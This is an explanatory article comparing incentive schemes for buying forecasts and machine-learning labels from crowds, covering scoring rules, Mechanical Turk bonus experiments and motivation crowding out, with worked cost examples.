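# Paying crowds for information: forecasting incentives compared with paid data collection for machine learning

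## Forecasts and labels as information bought from a crowd

Companies, governments and researchers often need information that their own staff don't have, and they can buy it from a crowd. This happens on a large scale in forecasting and in data collection for machine learning. Forecasting schemes ask people how likely a future event is and reward them according to what happens. Data-collection schemes ask people to label pictures, rate texts or take measurements, usually for a fixed rate with some check on quality, and computer programs then learn from the results. The two fields have mostly separate platforms and research literatures, but both have to work out how to pay strangers so that they put effort into a question and then report what they found.

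The requester is whoever pays for the information, such as a company buying labels or the sponsor of a question about next year's elections. The participants are the people paid to provide it. Labelling platforms call them workers or annotators, while forecasting sites call them forecasters, or traders if they buy and sell bets.

A forecaster sells the probability of an event that nobody can observe yet. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe an investor who pays an analyst to research whether a project will succeed. The analyst reports a probability, say 75%, and the investor uses it to decide whether to invest.

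A labeller sells a short answer about an item that already exists. The best-known case is ImageNet, a huge collection of pictures used to train and compare image-recognition programs. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), about 49,000 people from 167 countries labelled it through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They said whether each candidate picture showed the thing it was supposed to show. Because people make mistakes, the organisers had several workers judge the same picture and, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), counted it as a match only if a convincing majority said yes. In newer labelling work, people often judge which of two chatbot replies is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid people $14 an hour to compare pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories,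 then discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or abnormal-looking answers.

Other requesters want a quantity, such as the level of air pollution on a particular street. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) treats sensor readings, product reviews and answers to small online tasks as the same kind of purchase, because in each case better information takes the participant more effort.

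### Care and honesty

In this literature, effort means care that takes time or work, such as reading a document to the end, researching a question, or keeping a sensor in working order. The worker makes the effort and the requester benefits from it, but the requester sees only a result that depends partly on luck. A careful worker can still give a wrong label, and a worker who guesses will get about half of all evenly balanced yes/no questions right. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes it in general form.

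Getting participants to report honestly is a separate problem from getting them to make an effort. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) distinguishes participants who already have an opinion from those who must work to form one. Someone who has used a product already has an opinion of it and needs only a reason to report it truthfully. A worker who screens pictures for objectionable content has no opinion until she looks, and she could declare every picture clean without looking. Her pay has to give her a reason both to look and to report truthfully.

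A payment rule is incentive-compatible if participants expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. Liu and Saona point out that such a rule may not motivate careful work. If it pays an analyst too little extra for being well informed, the investor receives an honest but uninformed opinion.

Fixed pay gives workers no financial reason to look carefully. Suppose the time and attention needed for a careful look at an item are worth 5 cents to a worker. At a flat 10 cents an item, a worker who looks carefully nets 5 cents and one who guesses nets 10. At a dollar an item, they net 95 cents and a dollar, so guessing still pays 5 cents more. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment rules, makes the general point that if the reward does not depend on the answer, a self-interested person has no reason to make even a small effort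 to improve it.

A flat rate also pays the same for a true answer as for a false one, so any outside motive can decide which one a person gives. Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, mentions internet customers who could gain compensation by reporting a bad connection. Many people still do careful and truthful work for a flat rate out of pride, habit or interest, but the money adds no incentive for care or truthfulness.

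### When the requester learns the truth

To make pay depend on quality, the requester needs something to compare an answer with, most obviously the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, contrasts tomorrow's rain with tomorrow's mood. You can insure yourself against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a contract can refer to rain and a court can enforce the terms.

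Much of the information requesters buy falls between facts anyone can check, such as whether it rained, and private states only the respondent knows, such as a mood. Requesters can classify it by when the truth becomes known and for how many of the questions. Forecasts and labels both appear in every category.

| When the requester learns the truth | Forecasts | Labels and measurements |
|---|---|---|
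| Already | A past event the forecaster has not heard about, put in as a test | A picture that an expert has labelled |
| Later | Rain tomorrow; next quarter's sales | A scan that a biopsy will settle |
| For a sample only | Whether thousands of research findings would hold up, when laboratories can test a few hundred | A large set of medical clips, of which specialists label some |
| Never | What a policy would have done, if nobody adopts it | The better of two replies; the quality of a hotel |

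Requesters do not need to buy answers they already have, so they use questions with known answers mainly to learn about the participants. Labelling firms hide these "gold questions" among the ordinary items. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that monitoring every worker's answer takes as much work as doing all the tasks oneself, so checking everything this way would defeat the purpose.

When the truth will be known later, a forecaster's pay can depend on it. Proper scoring rules do this with formulas that pay for a stated probability so that the honest one has the highest expected pay. Prediction markets do it by letting people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. This is difficult when nobody knows how long the wait will be. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) gives the example of a best-of-three series in which Alice leads Bob 1–0 and a forecaster is paid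 as soon as the series ends. Alice can win the series in the next game, but Bob needs two more, so a forecaster who prefers money sooner gives extra weight to an Alice win.

If each game is a toss-up, Alice's true chance is 75%. Under Hoga and Lehmann's formula, which assumes a common scoring rule based on squared errors, a forecaster who values money after the second game 10% more than money after the third does best to report about 76%. One who values it twice as much does best to report 83%. The first error is trivial. The second requires heavy discounting, which is implausible over a weekend but easier to believe over the decades that a question about volcanic eruptions might stay open. Hoga and Lehmann also examined a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found strong evidence that real forecasters distort their forecasts in this way.

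Sometimes the correct answers will be known for only a few of the questions. DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted confidence scores for 3,000 publications in the social and behavioural sciences. Liu, Gordon and colleagues ran one of the crowds that scored them. In *Replication Markets* (2020), they expected laboratories to repeat only about 100 of the studies and to re-test about 150 more on existing data. Medical labelling has the same structure. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, six specialists classified 393 of 2,384 ultrasound clips. The researchers used 195 of those to train the users of a phone app and the other 198 to test the crowd's labels.

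Checking only some of the answers does little harm to honesty. Lehmann explains that if every answer is equally likely to be checked, all the expected payments shrink in proportion, so the report that was best before is still best. Care is harder to preserve because the expected reward for it shrinks while the effort it takes does not, so the requester has to increase the payments on the answers that are checked. Participants must also be unable to tell which answers will be checked. Liu, Gordon and colleagues worried that traders who guessed which studies the laboratories would pick might work on those and neglect the rest.

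For many questions, the person paying never learns the true answer. Faltings and Radanovic (2017) consider this the usual case in *Parametric Mechanisms for Unverifiable Information*, since no neutral evaluator exists for a restaurant review and nobody observes the answer to a hypothetical question. Lehmann adds a case in which the answer becomes known but one outcome prevents payment. A manager asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay afterwards. The forecaster will be paid only if the firm survives, so her best answer is zero, whatever she believes.

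A deeper problem with preference labels is that people may have no stable opinion to report. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time, but only 59% of the time when they had first called it slightly better. The test was small, with 75 comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found something similar in two larger collections of human judgments of the kind developers use to train chatbots. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and attribute the problem to questions about values.

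A requester who cannot check answers against the truth can still compare one participant's answer with another's, using a family of rules called peer prediction. Honesty then pays best only if enough of the other participants are honest too, whereas checking answers against the truth makes honesty pay best whatever everyone else does.

Whether a task is called forecasting or labelling therefore tells us little about which payment rules are available. In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs*, people outlined diseased skin in photographs, which is labelling work, but they competed for cash prizes by rank in 24-hour contests, as they might in a forecasting tournament. Liu, Gordon and colleagues bought forecasts, but most of their questions would never have an answer, so they used a peer prediction rule alongside their market.

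### Choosing questions and risking money

One practical difference between buying forecasts and buying labels is that forecasters usually choose their questions. In the first round of the replication project, 218 traders made 1,729 trades on 300 research claims, an average of fewer than six per claim, and they could skip claims that did not interest them. Letting forecasters choose keeps out some noise, because people who know nothing about a question can leave it alone, but the requester may learn little about questions that few forecasters find interesting.

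Labellers more often have to answer whatever items they are given, even when they have no idea of the answer. The skin-disease contests gave each entrant 200 pictures drawn at random from 3,000 and required an answer on all of them. In *Learning to Incentivize*, Liu and Chen (2016) also assume random assignment in their model of labelling work, where the typical task is to say whether a picture of cells contains cancer.

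The other difference is that a forecaster may stake money. A trader on a commercial prediction market buys a contract and loses the purchase price if the prediction is wrong. A labeller stakes only time, and the most a requester can do about a bad answer is refuse to pay for it and stop sending work. Economists call this condition limited liability, meaning that payments to the participant can be zero but never negative.

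Limited liability can apply to forecasters as well. Liu and Saona impose it on their analyst, and academic prediction markets tend to avoid asking traders for cash. *Predicting replicability* (2021) analyses four forecasting projects in which the organisers gave traders tokens to bet with, so traders could lose only what they had been given. A contract paid one token if a finding held up in a repeat study.

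### An example worker

A small example lets us compare payment rules in cents. A worker faces a yes/no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. If she guesses, she is right 50% of the time. If she looks carefully, she is right 80% of the time, but this takes effort that she values at 5 cents. Dasgupta and Ghosh use the same structure, in which no effort gives 50% accuracy and full effort gives more. The question could be whether a picture shows a dog or whether a team will win on Saturday. For the question about the team, she is 80% confident in one answer after looking carefully, and that is the probability she would honestly report.

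Several such workers may answer the same question, and their answers are assumed to be independent given the truth. This means that once the correct answer is fixed, one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. A wolf-like dog that fools everybody would break this assumption. Independence makes it worthwhile to buy several answers. The majority of three careful workers is right 89.6% of the time, but the majority of three guessers is right only 50% of the time, so buying more answers does not help if the workers are guessing.

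The worker is also risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average earnings. Many people are not, and Liu and Saona show that a sufficiently risk-averse analyst may report a forecast closer to 50% than she believes, to make the payment safer. The 50% accuracy for guessing is a simplification too, because an AI assistant can raise the accuracy of a worker who makes no effort. Yin, Su and Li (2026) study this complication in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

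We compare payment rules by the smallest expected pay per answer that makes the careful look worthwhile for this worker. That pay must be at least 5 cents, her cost for the look, and a requester who could watch her work would pay exactly that.

Suppose instead that the requester sees only the answer, learns the truth about every question, and can fine the worker. The requester can then pay 8⅓ cents for a right answer and fine the worker 8⅓ cents for a wrong one. Guessing earns nothing on average, while looking earns 80% of 8⅓ cents minus 20% of 8⅓ cents, which is 5 cents and exactly covers the effort. The requester still pays only 5 cents on average.

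Under limited liability, the requester cannot fine the worker for a wrong answer. The requester's best option is then to pay nothing for a wrong answer and 16⅔ cents for a right one. Looking raises the worker's chance of being right by 30 percentage points, and 30% of 16⅔ cents is 5 cents, just enough to cover her effort. A careful worker then collects 13⅓ cents on average. The 8⅓ cents beyond her effort is what she would earn by guessing, and if the requester paid her less, she would guess.

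## Fixed pay and quality bonuses in online labelling work

If flat pay gives workers no reason to be careful, a requester who raises the flat rate should get more answers but no better ones. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this on Mechanical Turk in 2009. In one experiment, workers put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. In a talk reported by The Penn Gazette, Watts said this is hard when traffic moves slowly. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* describes the other experiment, in which workers found words in a jumble of letters. Workers could do as many tasks as they liked. Those on higher pay did more tasks, but their work was no more accurate.

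Accounts differ on what the extra money rewarded. The Penn Gazette describes a bonus for accuracy, while *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes a fixed reward for each completed task. The result would be surprising with an accuracy bonus but not with a fixed reward, since workers would then gain by doing the minimum and moving on to the next task. The paper's description is probably more reliable, as the magazine was summarising a talk.

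Mason and Watts explained the result by anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount against the first number one sees. When they asked workers afterwards what fair pay would have been, workers typically named more than they had received, and the better-paid workers named higher sums. Some economists think people hold back effort when they feel underpaid. If so, better-paid workers who also expect more would feel just as underpaid as everyone else and work no harder.

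### A bonus for finding typos

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses on Mechanical Turk. The researchers offered 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words. They had secretly inserted 20 common spelling mistakes, so they could count how many each worker missed. One group got the 50 cents and heard nothing about a bonus. Another learned, after accepting the job, that everyone in it would get an extra dollar. A third group could earn the extra dollar by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found.

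Workers who had to earn the extra dollar found 1.3 more typos on average than those with no bonus, and so did workers who got it unconditionally. In each case, chance alone would produce such a gap about 4% of the time. Workers given the unconditional dollar were paid $1.50 each, while those offered the conditional one were paid 97 cents on average, because only about 47% of them earned it. Each additional typo therefore cost the requester about 77 cents with the unconditional dollar and 36 cents with the conditional one.

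It's odd that the unconditional dollar worked, since workers could have kept it even if their work was sloppy. Ho and colleagues suspected that workers did not believe this. On Mechanical Turk, a requester can reject work, in which case the worker earns nothing and her approval rating, which serves as her reputation on the site, goes down. A worker who doesn't know what standard she has to meet therefore has a reason to take some care even at a flat rate.

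To test this, the researchers promised half of each group the base pay if they found just one typo. The first typo was always near the top of the article, so this amounted to a guarantee. Workers with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it when there was no bonus, and 1.3 fewer when they got the unconditional dollar. The guarantee made no clear difference to workers who had to earn the bonus, perhaps because they already had a target in mind.

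### Where to set the standard, and how much to offer

In a second round of proofreading, Ho and colleagues varied the standard for earning the dollar bonus. Workers who had to match 25% of what others found caught 1.1 more typos than workers with no bonus, and those who had to match 75% caught 1.2 more, though the evidence for the 25% group was weaker. Workers who had to match 100% did not clearly beat the no-bonus group. Some may have given up on a bonus they thought was out of reach.

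Another group earned the dollar for finding at least five typos. The article had 20 typos, so a quarter of what others found could be at most five, and this standard was practically the same as the 25% one. Yet workers who had to reach 25% found 1.9 more typos than those who had to find five. By subtraction, the five-typo group found about 0.8 fewer typos than workers with no bonus. It seems that workers inferred from the low number how little would do, much as they had from the guarantee. Workers try harder when the standard depends on other workers' results, or on answers they can't see, because they are unsure where it lies.

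The size of the bonus also mattered. Ho and colleagues offered 5 cents, 50 cents or a dollar for reaching the 75% standard. The 5-cent bonus did not improve the work. Across the whole range, an extra dollar of bonus was associated with finding 1.4 more typos, and most of the gain came before the top of the range.

They then repeated the comparison on a different task, in which workers judged whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. So that people couldn't simply choose the best-paid version, they paid people 5 cents to join a contact list, randomly assigned 800 of them to four offers, and showed each person only her own offer. Workers offered a flat $1.50 did better than those offered a flat 50 cents, and about as well as those offered 50 cents who then received a surprise dollar. Workers offered 50 cents plus a dollar for getting 80% of the pairs right did better than each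 of the other three groups.

Ho and colleagues included the surprise dollar to rule out gratitude as an explanation for their results. On oDesk, a site for longer freelance jobs, Gilchrist and colleagues had found that workers hired at $3 an hour and then unexpectedly raised to $4 did better work than workers hired at $4 from the start. Ho and colleagues found no such effect, but their jobs took about nine minutes and the oDesk jobs took three hours, so unexpected extra pay may still improve work on longer jobs.

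### When more effort does not help

Bonuses can only improve work that a person could do better by trying harder. In a 1999 review of 74 laboratory studies, the economists Camerer and Hogarth found that pay for performance helped on tasks such as memorising or clerical coding, where effort improves the result. Ho and colleagues call such tasks effort-responsive. They measured effort by time spent and compared it with the quality of the work among workers who had no bonus, for the two tasks above and for transcribing handwriting and speech.

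| Task | Result of an extra minute's work | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 0.42 more typos found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Comparing pictures | 0.17 more pairs right | Better than any flat rate |
| Transcribing handwriting | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Transcribing speech | No clear gain | No clear gain |

The bonuses seem to have failed for different reasons in the two transcription tasks. In the handwriting task, 220 workers copied out two passages. Some were offered a bonus for getting 90% of the words right in one of the passages, but didn't know which one. Workers who weren't offered a bonus got 95.2% of the words right, so there was little room to improve. On the harder passage, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference that may be due to chance.

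For the speech task, Ho and colleagues deliberately chose ten short clips of speakers with heavy accents. Workers with no bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, which left plenty of room for improvement. Yet bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no clear difference among 400 workers. Of the 97 words in the clips, the 85% group did better than the no-bonus group on 52 and worse on 44, which is close to an even split. Extra effort doesn't help people make out words they can't recognise in an unfamiliar accent.

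Ho and colleagues recommend that requesters run a small pilot at a flat rate and plot each worker's time against the quality of their work. If slower workers do better, a bonus may be worth trying. The test is cheap, but it can mislead in both directions. Slower workers may do better because they are more conscientious, in which case hurried workers might not improve by slowing down. In a transcription task, the people who replay a clip most may be those who understand it least, which would hide a real benefit from replaying. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation, and it comes from only four tasks.

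A requester can avoid part of this problem by setting the time workers spend instead of observing it. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) did this with image classification by limiting how long workers could look at each picture. Raising the limit improved performance less and less, so after a certain point, paying people to look longer would have been a waste for most pictures. Some pictures did need longer, and an algorithm could identify them by comparing workers' answers.

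### Why "fixed" pay is partly conditional

Ho and colleagues put these results into a model of a worker who chooses how good her work will be. If she produces work of quality q, she expects to gain

U(q) = p · Pr(base | q) + b · Pr(bonus | q) − c(q).

Here p is the base pay and b the bonus. Pr(base | q) is her estimate of the chance of getting the base pay for work of quality q, and Pr(bonus | q) is the same for the bonus. c(q) is her cost of doing work of that quality, which can be negative if she enjoys doing the job well. Unlike the standard economic model, this one uses her beliefs about the probabilities, which may be wrong. Even if the requester accepts everything, her choice depends on whether she expects that.

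The model accounts for the effects of both the guarantee and higher flat pay. Once the base pay is certain, the first term is p whatever the worker does, so with no bonus she chooses the quality that takes the least effort. Adding a dollar to p raises her expected pay by Pr(base | q) dollars, which is more for better work if she fears rejection. Higher flat pay therefore encourages better work, or at least never discourages it. If she were certain of acceptance, the extra dollar would be worth the same at every quality and would not affect her choice.

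Suppose the example worker, who needs an extra 5 cents to look carefully, gets a flat 10 cents an answer and thinks the requester will reject 20% of guesses but only 5% of careful answers. Care then raises her expected pay by 15% of 10 cents, or 1½ cents, which isn't enough. The requester could raise the flat rate to 33⅓ cents, so that the lower risk of rejection is worth 5 cents to her. Or the requester could keep the 10 cents and add an 11⅔-cent bonus for a correct answer, which she'd earn 80% of the time if she took care. If the requester in fact accepts all the work, the flat rate costs 33⅓ cents an answer and the bonus scheme 19⅓. In the proofreading experiment, too, both kinds of extra pay made workers more careful, and the bonus did so at lower cost. Both schemes rely on a fear of rejection that workers would presumably lose if the requester never rejected anything. The experiments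 were too short to show how quickly that happens.

Ho and colleagues use the same idea to explain why Mason and Watts found no gain in quality. The earlier experiments gave workers extra instructions, which may have shown them what work would be acceptable. Nobody has tested this directly. The number of tasks each worker could do may matter more. Mason and Watts let people do one task after another, so spending longer on one meant giving up pay for the next, and a higher rate increased that loss. In the proofreading experiment, each worker could do the job only once, so the extra dollar created no such pressure to hurry.

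### Bonuses that seemed to make no difference

Before the proofreading experiments, studies conflicted on whether bonuses worked on Mechanical Turk. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared 14 ways of motivating workers and saw little difference in quality between most of them. Of the four that used bonuses or penalties for performance, only one clearly beat ordinary pay, and it docked workers for disagreeing with others. Ho and colleagues point out that the money at stake was only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent base. Their own 5-cent bonus, which had no effect, was also a tenth of the base pay.

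Yin, Chen and Sun found that the size of a bonus made no difference when workers were offered the same bonus on two tasks in a row. Each task paid 1 cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a target. Some workers had to click back and forth between two buttons more than 400 times in three minutes, and others had to find all five differences between two pictures. Workers offered 32 cents on both tasks did no better than workers offered 4 cents.

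All these bonuses were at least four times the base pay, and Ho and colleagues suggest that even the smallest may have drawn as much effort as workers were going to give. This fits their own finding that extra money helps less as the bonus grows. But Yin, Chen and Sun had no group without a bonus, so their data cannot show whether a bonus of any size helped. Another possible explanation for the clicking task is that workers didn't expect to earn the bonus, so raising it did little. The average worker managed fewer than 360 clicks, well short of the 400 needed.

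In the experiment, workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 between the two tasks improved by about 49 clicks more than those who stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4 fell behind those who stayed at 32 by about 64 clicks and found 0.76 fewer differences in the pictures. The proposed explanation is again anchoring, in which workers treat the first bonus as the normal rate and judge the next one against it. This doesn't fit the model of Ho and colleagues, in which a 32-cent bonus is worth the same whatever came before it. The analysis excluded workers who wrongly answered a question about what had happened to their bonus, so the results cover only people who noticed. The experiment had only two tasks in a row, so it doesn't show whether a steady series of raises would keep working.

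### Can a small reward backfire?

A tiny bonus might do harm if it reduces the motivation people already have. Psychologists call the wish to do something for its own sake intrinsic motivation, and they call the idea that pay can displace it crowding out. In a 1971 experiment, Edward Deci paid some students to solve a puzzle and then stopped paying them. Afterwards they spent less of their free time on the puzzle than students he had never paid.

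*Pay Enough - Or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) measured the effect of payments while they were still on offer. In the first experiment, 160 students in Haifa each received 60 shekels for taking a 50-question test of reasoning and calculation. Some received no extra pay, while others also earned a tenth of a shekel (about 3 US cents), 1 shekel or 3 shekels per correct answer. Students with no extra pay averaged 28.4 correct answers, compared with 23.1 at a tenth of a shekel, 34.7 at 1 shekel and 34.1 at 3 shekels. In the second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for pairs who could keep 1% and 219 for pairs who could keep 10%.

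People don't expect a small payment to worsen results. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 students a shekel for each question a test-taker got right, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker a tenth of it as an incentive. Forty-six chose to pay, and so gave up money for what were probably worse results.

The evidence that very small payments lower scores is weaker than the averages suggest. The gap on the test between no extra pay and a tenth of a shekel would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Much of it came from students who barely tried: 11 of the 40 on the tiny rate got fewer than 16 questions right, compared with 6 of the 40 with no extra pay. Without those students, the averages are 30.7 for the tiny rate and 33.1 for no extra pay, and the difference is not statistically significant. A comment on the same data in Decision Science News notes how much individuals varied. Median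 scores at the worst and best pay rates differed by 13 correct answers, no more than the gap between the lower and upper quartiles of the 1-shekel group.

Gneezy and Rustichini thought students inferred something about their situation from the rate of pay. In Dessi and Rustichini's (2011) explanation, a student who gets a fee for turning up and no extra pay per answer may conclude that the fee already covers doing her best. Paying for each answer turns the test into a trade, and a tenth of a shekel per answer is poor pay. The five-typo bonus may have worked similarly, with workers inferring from its terms how much was expected of them.

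Later tests have mostly not found that small payments do harm in paid online work. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) paid 9,800 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers who also earned 1 cent per 100 points pressed 33% more than workers with no piece rate, and a rate ten times higher added only another 7%. Even a tenth of a cent per 100 points, worth roughly 2 cents over the session, led workers to press 24% more than those with no piece rate. The 208 academic experts they surveyed had underestimated effort at this tiny rate by about 12% on average, and a sizeable share had expected crowding out. However, key-pressing is dull, so there may have been little enjoyment to spoil, and the experiment did not test whether payment makes people judge pictures more carefully.

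Enjoyable tasks are a better test of whether pay harms performance. For *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed over 100 earlier experiments and ran their own version of Deci's, in which they paid people for an interesting activity and then unexpectedly stopped paying them. Esteves-Sorenson told The MIT Press Reader that they found no evidence of harm and that many of the earlier studies were small.

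Crowding out seems to occur in some settings. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) reported it among donors, and Holzmeister and colleagues replicated that result in 2024. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (Dorner and Lancsar, 2023) tested the prediction that pay does more harm to people who were keen to begin with, using members of the general public. Most labellers on Mechanical Turk work for the money, so a tiny bonus there will probably just have no effect. Crowding out is a greater risk for projects that rely on enthusiasts. Even among paid workers, Nesta describes an experiment on labelling information from disasters in which higher pay sometimes lowered accuracy, though its organisers had trouble recruiting enough people.

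### What a correct answer costs

If we ignore fear of rejection and enjoyment of the task, the smallest bonus for a correct answer that makes care worthwhile is the cost of the effort divided by the gain in accuracy. For the example worker, this is 16⅔ cents. The bonus must be larger when effort improves accuracy less. In the table below, a careful look always costs the worker 5 cents, and only the accuracy changes.

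| Accuracy without care | Accuracy with care | Bonus per correct answer | Average cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 11.1 cents | 10.6 cents |
| 50% | 80% | 16.7 cents | 13.3 cents |
| 50% | 60% | 50 cents | 30 cents |
| 90% | 95% | $1.00 | 95 cents |

The last row is much like the handwriting task. For such work, a requester does better to pay a flat rate for several quick answers and take the majority. If three hurried workers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right 97.2% of the time. That is more accurate than one careful worker and needs no bonus.

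Ho and colleagues instead paid a lump sum for meeting a standard over a whole batch, which can be far cheaper than paying for each correct answer. Suppose the example worker answers 20 questions and earns a bonus only if at least 16 are right. She passes 0.6% of the time if she guesses throughout and 63% of the time if she looks carefully throughout. A bonus of about $1.60 is enough to make up for the effort of 20 careful looks, which she values at $1. The requester pays about $1.01 on average, or just over 5 cents an answer, which is barely more than the value of her effort. The batch standard is cheaper because a guesser almost never collects the bonus. When the requester pays for each correct answer, a guesser still collects half the time, and the careful worker has to earn more than that.

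The saving exposes the worker to a good deal of risk. After a dollar's worth of careful work, she has a 37% chance of getting nothing, and most people would want some base pay to accept that. The requester must also know the worker's costs and accuracy quite well. A worker who gets only 75% right with care would find it more profitable to guess, both at $1.60 a batch and at 16⅔ cents an answer, so a requester whose workers vary in accuracy has to offer more than these minimums.

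Neither kind of bonus gives a worker a reason to reveal how sure she is. Her best answer is "dog" whether she is 55% or 99% sure that a picture shows a dog, so the requester can't tell the two cases apart.

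## Scoring rules: paying for a stated probability

A requester who wants to know how sure a worker is can ask her for a probability and tie her pay to it. However, paying her in proportion to the probability she gave the actual outcome rewards exaggeration. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports these probabilities, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, it is 0.70.

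Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. Requesters need a strictly proper rule, since even a flat fee, which pays the same for every report, is proper.

### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes/no question, let p be the stated probability of yes, and let x be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. The requester pays

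a(1 − (x − p)²),

where a sets the scale. A forecaster who says 100% receives a if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. One who says 50% receives three-quarters of a either way.

Now suppose she believes that the chance of yes is q. With probability q the answer is yes and she loses (1 − p)² of the scale, and with probability 1 − q it is no and she loses p². Her expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

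The term q(1 − q) depends only on her belief, so her report cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero if she reports p = q and positive otherwise. Her expected payment is therefore highest when she reports her true belief, and any other report lowers it by a(p − q)².

The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). As she raises p, this score changes at the rate q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive while p is below q, zero at p = q and negative above it, so it is again highest when she reports her true belief.

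The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster never loses more than *a*, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule to requesters who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it makes forecasters think hard before calling something nearly impossible.

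A requester can multiply all the payments from a proper scoring rule by a positive number, or add a constant to them, and honest reporting will still be the forecaster's best strategy. But giving a prize to whoever scores highest can reward reckless forecasts. Some prediction markets also use scoring rules to set prices.

Machine-learning developers use the same formulas to train models. A program that classifies pictures outputs a probability for each possible label, and training adjusts the program to reduce an average penalty, known as the loss, over many labelled examples. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed. The average loss is lowest when the program's probabilities match the real frequencies, for the same reason that a paid forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. Unlike a developer training a program, a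 requester who buys forecasts from people also has to compensate them for their effort.

### How the shape of a rule rewards information

For any scoring rule, one can plot an honest forecaster's expected pay against her belief. Under the quadratic rule with a = 1, the curve is at 0.75 for a belief of 50% and rises to 1 at both ends. The mathematician Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that a strictly proper rule always gives a strictly convex curve, one that bends upwards throughout, and that every such curve gives a strictly proper rule. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) also credits McCarthy (1956) and Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with the link to convex functions.

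The payments come from the straight line that touches the curve at the stated probability. The line's height at 100% is the payment if the answer is yes, and its height at 0% is the payment if the answer is no. If a forecaster misreports, her expected payment is the line's height at the probability she actually believes. Because the curve bends upwards, the line is below it there, and the gap between them is what she expects to lose by misreporting.

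The bend in the curve also rewards research. Suppose the example worker starts at 50%, and research would move her to 80% or 20% with equal probability. Under the quadratic rule, the curve's height is 0.84 at both points and 0.75 at 50%, so research raises her expected pay by 0.09a. If the curve were a straight line, its average height at 20% and 80% would equal its height at 50%, and research would gain her nothing. Every strictly proper rule therefore rewards research to some extent, but the reward may be too small to justify the effort.

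### What an honest probability costs

The requester must set a at 55.6 cents for 0.09a to cover the worker's 5 cents of effort. After a careful look, the worker states 80% for the likelier answer and receives 53.3 cents if it is right and 20 cents if it is wrong, or 46.7 cents on average. Paying her only for correct answers cost 13.3 cents on average. The scoring rule costs more mostly because a worker who admits that she hasn't looked and says 50% still collects 41.7 cents every time.

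The scale has to be large because the quadratic rule is nearly flat around the honest report. With a at 55.6 cents, a worker who believes 80% loses about a seventh of a cent on average by saying 75%, and just over half a cent by saying 70%. She also loses little by skipping the research and reporting her old belief, since her expected loss is only a times the square of the difference between the two beliefs. If research moved her from 50% to 65% instead of 80%, she would gain a quarter as much under the quadratic rule, but half as much under a bonus for correct answers. If it moved her only to 55%, making the research worthwhile would take either a $1 bonus for a correct answer, which costs the requester 55 cents on average, or a quadratic scale of $20, which costs about $15.

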